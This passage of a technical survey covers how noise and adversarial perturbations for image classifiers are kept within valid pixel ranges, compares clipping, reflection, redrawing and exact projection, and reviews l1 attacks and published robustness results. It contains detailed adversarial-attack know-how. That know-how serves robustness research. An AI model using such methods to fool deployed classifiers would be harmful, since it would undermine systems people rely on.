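$$p(v)=\prod_i\frac{\mathbf 1[a\le v_i\le b]\;p_i(v_i)}{q_i}.$$

Each factor is the distribution of one noisy value given that it is in range, which is the same distribution a tester gets by redrawing that value until it fits. Keeping the values that already fit introduces no bias, because the values are independent of each other.

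Redrawing only the out-of-range values takes far fewer draws than rejecting whole images. Value $i$ takes $1/q_i$ draws on average, and these expected counts add up across the image, whereas under rejection the probabilities multiply. The MNIST digit takes about 600 random numbers beyond its initial 784, and the photograph takes about 45 extra. A program that redraws all the out-of-range values together would finish the digit in about ten or eleven rounds.

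Uniform noise needs no repeated draws at all. On the 0 to 1 scale, the tester draws each pixel directly from

$$[\max(0,\,x_i-e),\;\min(1,\,x_i+e)].$$

The max-norm ball is a cube, so its overlap with the box is also a separate interval for each pixel, and this rule therefore samples the allowed set uniformly. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the tester can draw $u$ uniformly between $\Phi(-x_i/\sigma)$ and $\Phi((1-x_i)/\sigma)$ and set the pixel to $x_i+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

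### Redrawing brightens black pixels more than clipping

Under uniform noise, redrawing changes a black pixel by an amount spread evenly between 0 and $e$, with a mean of $e/2$. This average brightness shift is twice the shift from clipping, but redrawing preserves the root-mean-square size of the noise at that pixel, while clipping reduces it.

The same doubling occurs with Gaussian noise. At $\sigma=0.2$, clipping brightens a black pixel by about 20 gray levels on average, and redrawing brightens it by about 41. Redrawing reduces the average contrast between black and white by 32%, compared with 16% for clipping. So a tester who switches from clipping to redrawing to avoid a distorted distribution gets a larger change in brightness.

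Reflection is a third way to treat the same draws. It folds each overshoot back into the valid range, and if the overshoot is larger than the whole range, the tester folds again at the opposite bound. At a black pixel, reflection makes negative changes positive. If the noise is symmetric and too weak to reach the opposite bound, reflection there gives the same distribution as redrawing.

Redrawing and reflection differ away from the bound. For a pixel at distance $d<e$ from the lower bound, redrawing spreads the changes evenly from $-d$ to $e$, which shifts the mean by $(e-d)/2$. Reflection moves the draws that overshot into the strip next to the bound, where they double the density. This shifts the mean by $(e-d)^2/(2e)$, twice the shift from clipping.

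| Under uniform noise from $-e$ to $e$ | Clipping | Reflection | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of a black pixel | $e/4$ | $e/2$ | $e/2$ |
| Mean shift at distance $e/2$ from black | $e/16$ | $e/8$ | $e/4$ |
| Chance that a black pixel keeps its value | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Reflection, like clipping, never makes a change larger, so a raw sample inside the ball stays inside it. If a change of size $t$ moves a value past a bound at distance $d$, the reflected value is $|t-2d|$ from the original, which is never more than $t$.

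### What if the pixels share a budget?

The argument for redrawing depends on the noise being independent across pixel values. Noise drawn uniformly from a Euclidean or $\ell_1$ ball is not independent, because a large change to one value limits how much the others can change.

*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses the usual sampling method, which draws one random number per value from a distribution suited to the norm, then divides all of them by their joint norm. It also multiplies them by a common factor $w^{1/d}$, where $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $d$ is the number of values, so that the samples fill the ball evenly. Because the joint norm and the common factor affect every pixel, a tester cannot replace one pixel's change without changing the others.

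Redrawing one out-of-range change without regard to the others can put the perturbation outside the ball. Suppose an image has two values and the budget is a Euclidean length of 1, in arbitrary units. The first value is black, the second has plenty of room, and the raw changes are −0.3 and 0.8. The first change would take its value below black, so the tester redraws it and may get 0.9. The perturbation then has a length of about 1.2, which exceeds the budget.

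Restricting the new draw to the remaining budget keeps the sample in the ball but can still give the wrong distribution. Suppose the first value is now 0.5 units above black. When the second change is 0, the first change ranges from −1 to 1 and takes the value out of the valid range a quarter of the time. When the second change is 0.9, the first can only range from −0.44 to 0.44, so the value always stays valid. Rejection would discard some samples with a small second change and keep all those with a large one. Redrawing only the first value keeps every second change, so small ones come up too often.

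These errors are usually small when an image has thousands of pixels, because each pixel uses a tiny part of the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image and a Euclidean budget of 0.5, a typical change is about 2.3 gray levels. However, the result is no longer uniform on the allowed set, and the tester should not describe it as uniform.

Rejecting the whole sample would be exact, but it is as impractical as before. The ball is symmetric, so each boundary pixel still has an independent, even chance of moving out of range. For an image with $k$ boundary pixels, the probability of accepting a sample is therefore still at most $2^{-k}$.

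Reflection produces exactly uniform samples if every pixel value is either at a bound or at least the full budget away from both bounds. The allowed set is then the part of the ball in which all pixels at a bound move inwards, and reflection folds the rest of the ball evenly onto this part. Real images also contain values close to a bound but not at it, and for these reflection produces the extra density described above. In the CIFAR-10 example, this matters only for values within about ten gray levels of black or white.

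### Sampling the allowed set with a Markov chain

A Markov chain sampler handles the general case. It starts from one valid point and takes many small random steps, with rules that make every part of the set equally likely in the long run. In the hit-and-run method, each step has three parts:

1. Choose a random direction from the current point.
2. Find the stretch of that line which lies inside the allowed set.
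3. Move to a random point on that stretch.

*Sampling of Shape Expressions* (2021), which uses hit-and-run to generate signals of a given shape, explains that the chain converges to a uniform distribution. If the set is convex, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. The allowed set is convex for the max, Euclidean and $\ell_1$ norms because it is the intersection of a ball and a box, which are both convex.

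However, the original image can be a poor starting point for the chain. If it has hundreds of black pixels, almost any random direction raises some and lowers others. Moving either way along that direction immediately pushes some pixels below the valid range, so the chain stays where it is.

A variant that changes one coordinate at a time avoids this trap. Let $\delta_j$ be the current change to value $j$ and $\varepsilon$ the Euclidean budget. The other values leave room for a change of at most

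$$R_i=\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_j^2}$$

to value $i$. The sampler draws the new change uniformly between $\max(-x_i,-R_i)$ and $\min(1-x_i,R_i)$, then goes on to another value. For an $\ell_1$ budget, $R_i$ is the budget minus the sum of the other absolute changes. *Sampling of Shape Expressions* reports that this variant is faster in practice, although it may need more steps, because each step is so simple.

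However, successive samples in the chain resemble each other, so the tester has to run many steps between the images that go to the classifier. A reflected sample from the ball is a good starting point because it already lies in the allowed set and comes from a distribution close to the right one.

### A failure probability needs an input distribution

These sampling rules produce different noise distributions, so they can give different failure rates for the same classifier and image, each correct for its own distribution. Suppose a classifier fails only when ten particular black pixels all brighten by more than $e/2$. Under uniform noise with clipping, each pixel does so with probability 1/4, so the failure probability is about one in a million. With redrawing, each does so with probability 1/2, so the failure probability is about one in a thousand.

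Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, build this dependence into their definition. They give each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct one. The classifier fails when the score is zero or more. They then choose an input model $p$, a probability distribution over the inputs to be tested, and define the failure probability as

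$$\mathcal I[p,s]=P_{X\sim p}(s(X)\ge0)=\int \mathbf 1[s(x)\ge0]\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The input model can restrict which inputs count, so it is the natural place to state the valid pixel range. Redrawing out-of-range samples makes $p$ a truncated density, while clipping them puts some of the probability exactly at the bounds.

The choice of noise distribution can substantially change a classifier's score. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of noise at a radius of 0.1. It kept the correct label for 61.65% of samples under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise. A version trained on adversarial examples scored 96.59%, 94.5% and 94.34%. The experiment compared noise distributions, not ways of handling out-of-range values, but it suggests that such choices affect the scores of fragile classifiers most.

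*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier as robust if it correctly labels more than a chosen share of the ball's volume. The formula uses the whole ball, including images outside the valid pixel range. For a digit with 600 black pixels, valid images occupy at most $10^{-181}$ of that volume, so a classifier could mislabel every valid image in the ball and still pass at any tolerance a tester would choose. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like this, but the share of volume labeled correctly cannot by itself rule it out.

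A statistical guarantee also covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, prove that if enough random samples all get the right label rather than a chosen wrong one, the probability of that confusion is below a set limit with high confidence. Their formula requires about 25,000 samples to certify a limit of 0.1% with 99.999% confidence. The theorem works for any input distribution, including a truncated one. In their MNIST experiments, they used the uniform distribution on the max-norm ball, which they define without a limit on pixel values.

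### Estimating very rare failures

Direct sampling works poorly if failures are very rare. To see one failure with a probability of $10^{-12}$, a tester needs about a trillion samples on average. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input model and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that only the top 10% of the scores reach. This 10% is the first factor in the estimate.
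3. Copy inputs from that top group until there are $N$ again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps, refusing any step that takes its score below the level. This makes the copies different from each other.
5. Repeat from the second step with a higher level, until the level reaches zero, where the classifier fails. Multiply all the factors.

Estimating a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ takes about twelve levels. With their usual setting of 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, that requires around 120 million classifier runs.

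Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties, 172 had at least one counterexample, and splitting found one for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Direct sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes and missed eight. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates from splitting matched those from direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare.

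Adding the pixel range to this algorithm is easy. For uniform noise, the tester draws the initial inputs from the truncated intervals and then rejects any random step that leaves them. Rejecting a step takes much less computation than rejecting an image, because the input stays where it is and the tester draws another step. The steps have to be small even without the pixel range, since the max-norm budget bounds every value above and below.

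The tester can also reflect steps at the bounds instead of rejecting them. If the steps are symmetric, a reflected move from one point to another is as likely as the reverse move, so a uniform distribution stays uniform, with no extra density at the edge.

It is unclear whether Webb and colleagues restricted their image samples in this way. They describe a uniform distribution over a max-norm ball around each image, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and note that a budget of 1 fills the entire space. That remark is consistent with cutting the ball off at the pixel bounds. Without a cut-off, each pixel would range over an interval of length 2, and valid images would make up only $2^{-784}$ of the ball for an MNIST digit. But neither the text nor the appendices give a rule for out-of-range values, so anyone reproducing the results would have to check the released code.

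The meaning of the smallest estimates depends on whether sampling was restricted to valid images. In an experiment on 50 MNIST digits, any probability below $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$, was treated as zero. If sampling was unrestricted, all the valid images around a digit with more than 360 black pixels would together have a probability below that threshold, so an estimate of zero would give no information about failures among them. If sampling was truncated to the valid range, the same estimate would be strong evidence that such failures are extremely rare.

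### Do recent studies state their choice?

The standard definition does not specify how to handle out-of-range samples. The version that Zhang and colleagues use for medical images, which *PRBench* shares, sets no condition on pixel values. Any such condition would have to come from the local input distribution, which Zhang and colleagues identify with the input model of earlier work. The *PRBench* estimator does not add one either. The noise type and radius therefore do not fully specify the input distribution.

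In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train classifiers on perturbed images to reduce the probability of failure. Their main theorem requires the perturbed images to follow a density on the box $[0,1]^d$. For the Gaussian they use, this means a truncated Gaussian, the distribution that rejecting or redrawing out-of-range samples would produce.

Their training algorithm enforces the bounds by projection instead. It generates each adversarial example with a chain that starts at a random point in the box, adds noise, and then moves towards images that are close to the original but likely to fool the classifier. After the noise and again after the move, it projects the image onto the box by clipping each value. Projection can leave many values exactly at 0 or 1, whereas a truncated density gives those exact values zero probability. They assume in their analysis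 that the chain samples its intended distribution exactly, which a finite number of projected steps can only approximate.

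## When is clipping the same as projection?

If the valid pixel range is the only limit, as in the training algorithm just described, clipping and projection are the same operation. Most robustness tests also have a budget, so a sample can break two limits at once. Projection enforces both limits by moving the raw sample $u$ to the nearest point of the allowed set $S$:

$$P_S(u)=\arg\min_{z\in S}\|z-u\|_2.$$

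Projection finds the nearest valid image within the budget, using Euclidean distance even if the test measures its budget in another norm. For a max-norm budget, clipping finds this image exactly. For other norms, many programs project onto the ball and then clip as a shortcut. The result is a valid image within the budget, but often not the nearest one.

### Where projection enters a search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard guided search. It starts at or near the original image and repeats two steps:

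1. Move the current image $x^{(t)}$ in a direction that raises the classifier's loss $L$, a measure of its error: $u=x^{(t)}+\eta\,s(\nabla L(x^{(t)}))$. Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the function $s$ turns the gradient into a direction.
2. Project the result onto the allowed set: $x^{(t+1)}=P_S(u)$.

Neither limit constrains the first step. Once the search reaches the edge of the ball, most steps overshoot it, and the projection determines where the next step starts. A poor projection therefore affects every later step.

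Clipping is the same as projection when the raw sample is inside the ball, whatever the norm. Clipping moves the sample to the nearest point of the box and, as shown earlier, never takes it out of the ball, so the result is in the allowed set. No other allowed point can be nearer, because the allowed set is part of the box. Random noise drawn within the budget therefore only needs clipping. Clipping and projection can differ only if the raw sample is outside the ball, which happens very often in a guided search.

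### Max norm: one interval per value

For a max-norm budget $\varepsilon$, each value has its own allowed interval, from $\max(0,x_i-\varepsilon)$ to $\min(1,x_i+\varepsilon)$. The squared distance to the raw sample is a sum with one term per value, so clipping each value to its interval gives the nearest allowed point, which is the projection. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that applying the two limits one after the other, in either order, gives the same point. For example, take a pixel at 250 with a budget of 8 gray levels and a raw value of 262. Applying the budget first gives 258, which the valid range then reduces to 255. Applying the valid range first gives 255, which is already within the budget.

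### Euclidean norm: the order matters

A Euclidean perturbation budget is shared across all pixel values, so if the valid range stops one value from changing, the others can change more. A program that applies the two limits separately may leave that part of the budget unused.

Projecting onto a Euclidean ball means shrinking the whole perturbation by one factor until its length equals the budget. For example, suppose an image has two values $x=(0.9,0.5)$, the raw sample is $u=(1.4,0.8)$ and the budget is 0.25. The raw change is (0.5, 0.3), but the first value can increase by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1.

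| Method | Result | Budget used | Distance from the raw sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then clip | (1.000, 0.629) | 0.163 | 0.435 |
| Clip, then ball | (0.979, 0.737) | 0.250 | 0.426 |
| Exact projection | (1.000, 0.729) | 0.250 | 0.406 |

If the program projects onto the ball first, the large overshoot of the first value counts towards the length of the perturbation, so the projection shrinks the change to the second value too much. Clipping then removes the overshoot but doesn't restore the second value's change. If the program clips first, the projection then pulls the first value away from white, although it could have stayed there.

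Clipping and projecting onto the ball give an allowed point in either order. Liang and colleagues call projecting onto the ball and then clipping "lazy" projection, and report that clipping first comes much closer to the exact projection in practice. AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of attacks, clips first in its Euclidean version of PGD.

The exact answer is not much harder to compute. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derive it for a raw change $a$:

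$$\delta_i=\operatorname{clip}_{-x_i,\,1-x_i}\!\left(\frac{a_i}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

If the clipped change already fits the budget, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the value at which the clipped length equals the budget, and the program finds it by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The equation for $\lambda$ is the same as in clipping-aware rescaling, used here to shrink a perturbation that is too long. In the example, the common factor $1/(1+\lambda)$ is about 0.76.

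### ℓ0 norm: ranking pixels by gain

An $\ell_0$ budget allows changes to at most $k$ pixels, so projection has to choose which pixels to keep. Two years before *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, gave a simple rule, which counts a colour pixel once even if all three of its channels change:

1. Clip every value to the valid range.
2. Calculate each pixel's gain, which is the squared distance from its raw value to its original value, minus the squared distance from its raw value to its clipped value.
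3. Keep the clipped values of the $k$ pixels with the largest gains and restore all the others to their original values.

A pixel's gain is how much closer the result gets to the raw sample if that pixel keeps its change. Suppose a greyscale image has three pixels and the budget allows one change.

| Original value | Raw value | Raw change | Clipped change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.21 − 1.00 = 0.21 |
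| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |

The exact projection keeps the change to the 0.6 pixel. A program that ranks pixels by their raw changes and then clips would keep the change to the 0.9 pixel, which clipping shrinks to 0.1. One that clips first and then ranks by the remaining changes would keep the change to the 0.2 pixel. So neither order gives the nearest point here.

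The same rule works with an extra max-norm limit on each value if the first step uses the combined interval from the max-norm case instead of the range from 0 to 1.

### ℓ1 norm: the exact solution

Projection onto an $\ell_1$ ball shrinks every change by the same amount $\lambda$, or to zero if the change is smaller than $\lambda$. This is why $\ell_1$ searches tend to produce sparse perturbations.

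The box adds one more limit. Write $\gamma_i$ for the room that value $i$ has in the direction of its change. Croce and Hein prove that the size of each change after exact projection is

$$w_i=\max\{0,\;\min\{|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\;\gamma_i\}\}.$$

Again, $\lambda$ is zero if the clipped changes fit the budget. If they don't, $\lambda$ is the threshold at which the $w_i$ add up exactly to the budget. Wang and colleagues had published the same form of solution earlier, also with bisection. Croce and Hein, who learned of that work only after their own paper had been accepted, contributed a sorting algorithm that finds the threshold directly.

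As $\lambda$ rises from zero, a value that overshoots its bound at first stays at the bound. Its change starts to shrink when $\lambda$ reaches $|u_i-x_i|-\gamma_i$ and disappears when $\lambda$ reaches $|u_i-x_i|$. The total change is therefore made of straight pieces, as in clipping-aware rescaling, and the algorithm goes through them in order:

1. Clip the raw sample and add up the sizes of the changes. If the total is within the budget, stop.
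2. List the two breakpoints of every value and sort the list.
3. Raise $\lambda$ from zero, one breakpoint at a time. On each piece, the total falls at a rate equal to the number of changes that are currently shrinking.
4. On the piece where the total reaches the budget, calculate $\lambda$ by linear interpolation.

Sorting takes most of the time. It needs on the order of $d\log d$ operations for $d$ values, the same as projection onto the $\ell_1$ ball alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 breakpoints, and sorting them takes very little time compared with running a neural network.

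### A two-value example

Take $x=(0.9,0.5)$ again, with a raw sample $u=(1.4,0.6)$ and an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.4. The raw changes are 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6.

The shortcut first projects onto the ball by subtracting 0.1 from both changes. This leaves changes of 0.4 and 0, which give the point (1.3, 0.5). Clipping then gives (1.0, 0.5). The final perturbation uses only 0.1 of the budget, and the second value is the same as in the original image.

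The exact projection starts from the clipped changes, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sum of 0.2 is within the budget, so the threshold is zero and the result is (1.0, 0.6). The shortcut unnecessarily removed the second value's change to make room in the budget for an overshoot that clipping would remove anyway.

With a smaller budget of 0.15, the threshold $\lambda$ must be positive, because the total change at $\lambda=0$ is 0.2. The first value stays at its bound until $\lambda$ reaches 0.4, so only the second change shrinks, and the total reaches 0.15 at $\lambda=0.05$. The exact projection is (1.0, 0.55), whereas the shortcut gives (1.0, 0.5) again. Clipping first and then projecting onto the ball gives (0.975, 0.575), so this order isn't exact either.

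### Why the shortcut lands closer to the original

Croce and Hein prove that this loss is systematic. If $A(u)$ is the result of projecting onto the ball and then clipping, then for every raw sample

$$\|P_S(u)-x\|_1\ge\|A(u)-x\|_1.$$

Projecting onto the ball and then clipping never gives an image farther from the original than the exact projection does. When the raw sample is outside the ball and its projection onto the ball has values outside the valid range, the clipped image is strictly closer to the original if the exact projection lies on the ball's surface, or if at least one raw value is within the valid range and differs from its original value.

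The shortcut first projects onto the ball, which gives a perturbation whose size equals the budget. Clipping then removes the overshoot, so the final perturbation is smaller than the budget. If the exact projection uses the whole budget, its result is therefore farther from the original than the shortcut's. If it doesn't, its threshold is zero and it only clips the raw sample. The shortcut reduces every change by a positive amount before clipping, so none of its changes can be larger than those of the exact projection, and any change that was already within the valid range becomes smaller. In the example with a budget of 0.4, the change to the second value becomes smaller for this reason.

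Strictly speaking, a search that uses the shortcut can still reach every allowed point, although Croce and Hein describe part of the allowed set as hidden from such a search. It can reach them all because both operations leave an allowed point where it is. But the shortcut keeps moving the search inwards, and the images with the highest loss are usually at the edge of the allowed set.

To measure this pull, they simulated single steps from random images and random starting perturbations. Each step was as long as the whole budget of 12, and they compared the two projections over 100 samples for each level of sparsity. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the shortcut landed far inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE, an $\ell_1$ version of PGD that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, changes 31 values at a time on CIFAR-10. However, its usual step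 size is about 3, a quarter of the simulated one, so the simulation probably overstates the effect on SLIDE.

### Why the box spreads out the steepest step

The box also affects the direction of a good step. Consider the step that raises the loss most, to first order, within an $\ell_1$ budget of 12. Without the box, this step changes only the value with the largest gradient, and changes it by 12. If that value starts at mid-grey, clipping reduces the change to 0.5 and leaves the other 11.5 of the budget unused.

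With the box, the best step takes the values in order of gradient size and moves each one all the way to its bound until the budget runs out, which may leave the last value partway. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move 0.5 on average, so using up a budget of 12 takes about 24 values. The exact average is 24.67 because the last value can usually move further than the step needs, so the chosen values could together move about 12.33 on average. Croce and Hein conclude that twice the budget is a reasonable rough guide to the number of values.

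The number of values that the best step changes depends on the image. If every pixel is black or white, each value can move by up to 1 or not at all, depending on the sign of its gradient, and the best step changes exactly 12 values.

This partly justifies what earlier attacks did for practical reasons. SLIDE always changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients, because changing one value at a time would be too slow. Croce and Hein vary this number in their attack, $\ell_1$-APGD, which starts by changing a fifth of all values, then reduces the number according to how many values differ from the original in the best image found so far. It also adjusts its step size and uses the exact projection throughout. A stronger version takes the first 60% of its steps in larger balls, with radii of three times and then twice the budget, before projecting the result onto the actual allowed set and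 continuing from there.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Croce and Hein tested twelve classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with $\ell_1$ budgets of 8 and 12. Most came from other groups, which had designed them to resist perturbations bounded in the max norm, the Euclidean norm or several norms at once. Croce and Hein trained one themselves on images generated with $\ell_1$-APGD.

Their full evaluation, $\ell_1$-AutoAttack, is an ensemble of two versions of $\ell_1$-APGD with different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

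Earlier papers had published the robust accuracy of five classifiers at a budget of 12. Maini, Wong and Kolter had trained two of them, called AVG and MSD. The other three came from Madaan and colleagues, from Xu and Yang, and from Kim, Tack and Hwang. The last group couldn't share its original models, so Croce and Hein retrained one with the published code. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with SLIDE run ten times per image.

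| Classifier | Originally reported | SLIDE alone | Five older attacks combined | $\ell_1$-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0 | 51.7 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 55.1 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, retrained | 81.2 | 19.9 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

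Every reported figure was too high, two of them by a wide margin. The large drops came mostly from using stronger attacks, and more of them, than the original papers had, so the projection does not account for all of the error. SLIDE in its original form uses the ball-then-clip shortcut, yet it lowers the figure for Xu and Yang's classifier from 59.6% to 13.9%. Five older attacks together, including SLIDE, do about as well as $\ell_1$-AutoAttack on all five classifiers, although they need more than twice the computation.

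The ensemble matters most if a defence distorts the gradients that other attacks depend on. One of the twelve classifiers, from Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, kept 32.2% robust accuracy against the better version of $\ell_1$-APGD. Square Attack lowered this to 20.2%, and the whole ensemble to 16.9%.

### How much does the projection itself contribute?

Croce and Hein ran four PGD attacks twice, once with the exact projection and once with the shortcut, and changed nothing else. The attacks were SLIDE, Maini and colleagues' version of PGD, and the two versions of $\ell_1$-APGD. Each attack ran for 100 steps on 1,000 images, against one classifier trained for $\ell_1$ robustness and one trained for Euclidean robustness.

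The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and large for $\ell_1$-APGD, and it was clearest on the Euclidean classifier. The larger gain for $\ell_1$-APGD fits the simulation, because that attack starts with a step size equal to the whole budget, which leaves more overshoot for clipping to remove. The results are shown as curves for two classifiers, so they don't give a typical percentage-point difference that a tester could use to correct an old result.

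The other changes in $\ell_1$-APGD matter too. With 100 steps, it reduced the robust accuracy of the AVG classifier to 50.4%, compared with 53.8% for SLIDE. Croce and Hein also tried five settings for the number of values that SLIDE changes, and the best one reduced the accuracy to 51.8%. This closed more than half of the gap without changing the projection.

Exact projection is still worth using because it adds very little computing time. On one CIFAR-10 network, SLIDE took about 25 seconds for 1,000 images and $\ell_1$-APGD about 27.

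Exact projection also helps random search. Square Attack normally creates perturbations on the surface of the ball and clips them, which worked poorly for $\ell_1$. Croce and Hein instead multiply the candidate perturbation by three before projecting it exactly. A candidate inside the ball would only be clipped, losing part of its budget. The enlarged candidate is usually outside the ball, so the projection can give the unused budget to other values.

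The choice of attack also matters for training. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 on images from a 10-step SLIDE attack. The network remained very robust against that attack, but after about 4,000 training steps its accuracy against a 100-step $\ell_1$-APGD attack fell to nearly zero. Training with $\ell_1$-APGD avoided this collapse and gave a robust accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 51.9% for the next best classifier. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's fixed sparsity caused the collapse, because the network sees only one kind of perturbation. They did not test whether the projection contributes.

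### Adding a limit on each value

An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change but allows a few values to change a lot. The October 2026 study *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* added a cap $c$ on the change to any single value, which means projecting onto three limits at once. The cap and the valid range combine into one interval per value, as in the max-norm case, and the solution has the same form as before:

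$$z_i=\operatorname{clip}_{\ell_i,\,u_i}\big(\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max\{|v_i|-\lambda,0\}\big),$$

where $v$ is the proposed perturbation. The upper limit $u_i$ is the cap $c$ or the room up to white, whichever is smaller, and the lower limit $\ell_i$ is minus the smaller of $c$ and the room down to black. The study finds $\lambda$ with 32 rounds of bisection. It also checked the code on random inputs. The output had to satisfy all three limits, a perturbation that was already allowed had to stay unchanged, and with $c=1$ the result had to match the usual projection onto the $\ell_1$ ball and the box.

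Most attacks worked nearly as well without large changes. The study ran three attacks on six ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate under some cap of 32 gray levels or less. Results varied more for classifiers trained to resist attacks. For two of them, $\ell_1$-APGD fell below 95% of its uncapped success rate under every cap tested.

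The study also compared projecting at every step with clipping a finished perturbation to the cap. It used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, a budget of 4 and a cap of 16 gray levels. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Clipped to the cap afterwards | Projected at every step |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-APGD | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN | 3.83% | 91.94% |

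Both methods obey the same limits, but clipping afterwards wastes part of the budget. FMN looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its perturbations are barely large enough to work, which probably explains why nearly all of them failed after clipping. These gaps are for a cap of 16 gray levels, which is far tighter than the valid pixel range for most pixel values, so they don't measure how much an attack loses from clipping to the valid range alone.

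In the study, SLIDE used its original projection without a cap but the exact joint projection with one. Comparing the results with and without a cap therefore mixes the effect of the cap with the effect of a better projection, as noted in the study.

A search can miss many faults even with exact projection. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32 gray levels. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search missed faults in at least 15% of the images. On a ResNet-50, a cap of 64 gray levels raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, but repeating the search five times reduced this advantage to 2 points.

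### What current ℓ1 evaluations use

$\ell_1$-AutoAttack is still the usual reference. The October 2026 study took its $\ell_1$-APGD code from the official package and ran the full ensemble to check its uncapped attacks. On 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble succeeded on 98.5%, against 96.2% for $\ell_1$-APGD alone and 95.7% for FMN.

A newer approach combines attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built such ensembles for all four norms, restricted the search to the valid pixel range, and estimated robust accuracy at every perturbation budget instead of one. They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the $\ell_1$ norm, their ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 defences with 4,000 passes through the classifier,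 and on all 13 with 12,000.

No common leaderboard yet ranks classifiers by their robustness to sparse perturbations. RobustBench, the best-known benchmark for robust classifiers, ranked them only under the Euclidean and max norms when Liang and colleagues described its leaderboards in 2023, and Scionis and colleagues write that available benchmarks still omit sparse perturbations. Published $\ell_1$ figures therefore come from separate papers with their own attack code, and a reader may have to check that code to learn which projection each paper used.

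## Should the bounds act during a search or after it?

Projected gradient descent applies the pixel bounds after every step. A simpler program could ignore them while it searches and clip only the final image. The clipped image would be valid, but clipping might remove the changes that fooled the classifier.

In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested how clipping affects a sparse search. They adapted DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, to minimise the $\ell_1$ norm. On ImageNet photographs, this $\ell_1$-DeepFool fooled the network VGG-16 almost 100% of the time while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 of the 50,176 in a photograph. When they clipped the finished images to the range from 0 to 255, the success rate fell to 13%, so nearly nine in ten of the apparent successes depended on pixel values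 outside that range. Clipping during the search did not improve the results.

### Why sparse perturbations lose more to clipping

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image. Suppose the correct label leads a rival by a score of $g$, and changing value $i$ by $r_i$ reduces this lead by $w_ir_i$. The label changes at the decision boundary, where $\sum_i w_ir_i=g$. Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and the choice of norm determines which one the attack uses:

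- The smallest perturbation in the Euclidean norm spreads the change over all values, with $r_i=g\,w_i/\sum_j w_j^2$.
- The smallest perturbation in the $\ell_1$ norm changes only the value with the largest weight, by $g/w_d$.

For example, if an image has 10,000 values on the 0 to 1 scale, the weights are all 1 or −1, and the lead is 10, the Euclidean solution changes every value by 0.001, about a quarter of a gray level. If 1% of the values are at a bound and half of those would move outward, clipping removes 0.5% of the effect. The $\ell_1$ solution changes a single value by 10. Clipping reduces that change to at most 1, which removes at least 90% of the effect.

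Modas and colleagues point out that most attacks with dense perturbations ignore the bounds during the search, and that clipping the image afterwards weakens these attacks only slightly. This is more convincing for photographs than for MNIST digits, where clipping removes far more of the perturbation.

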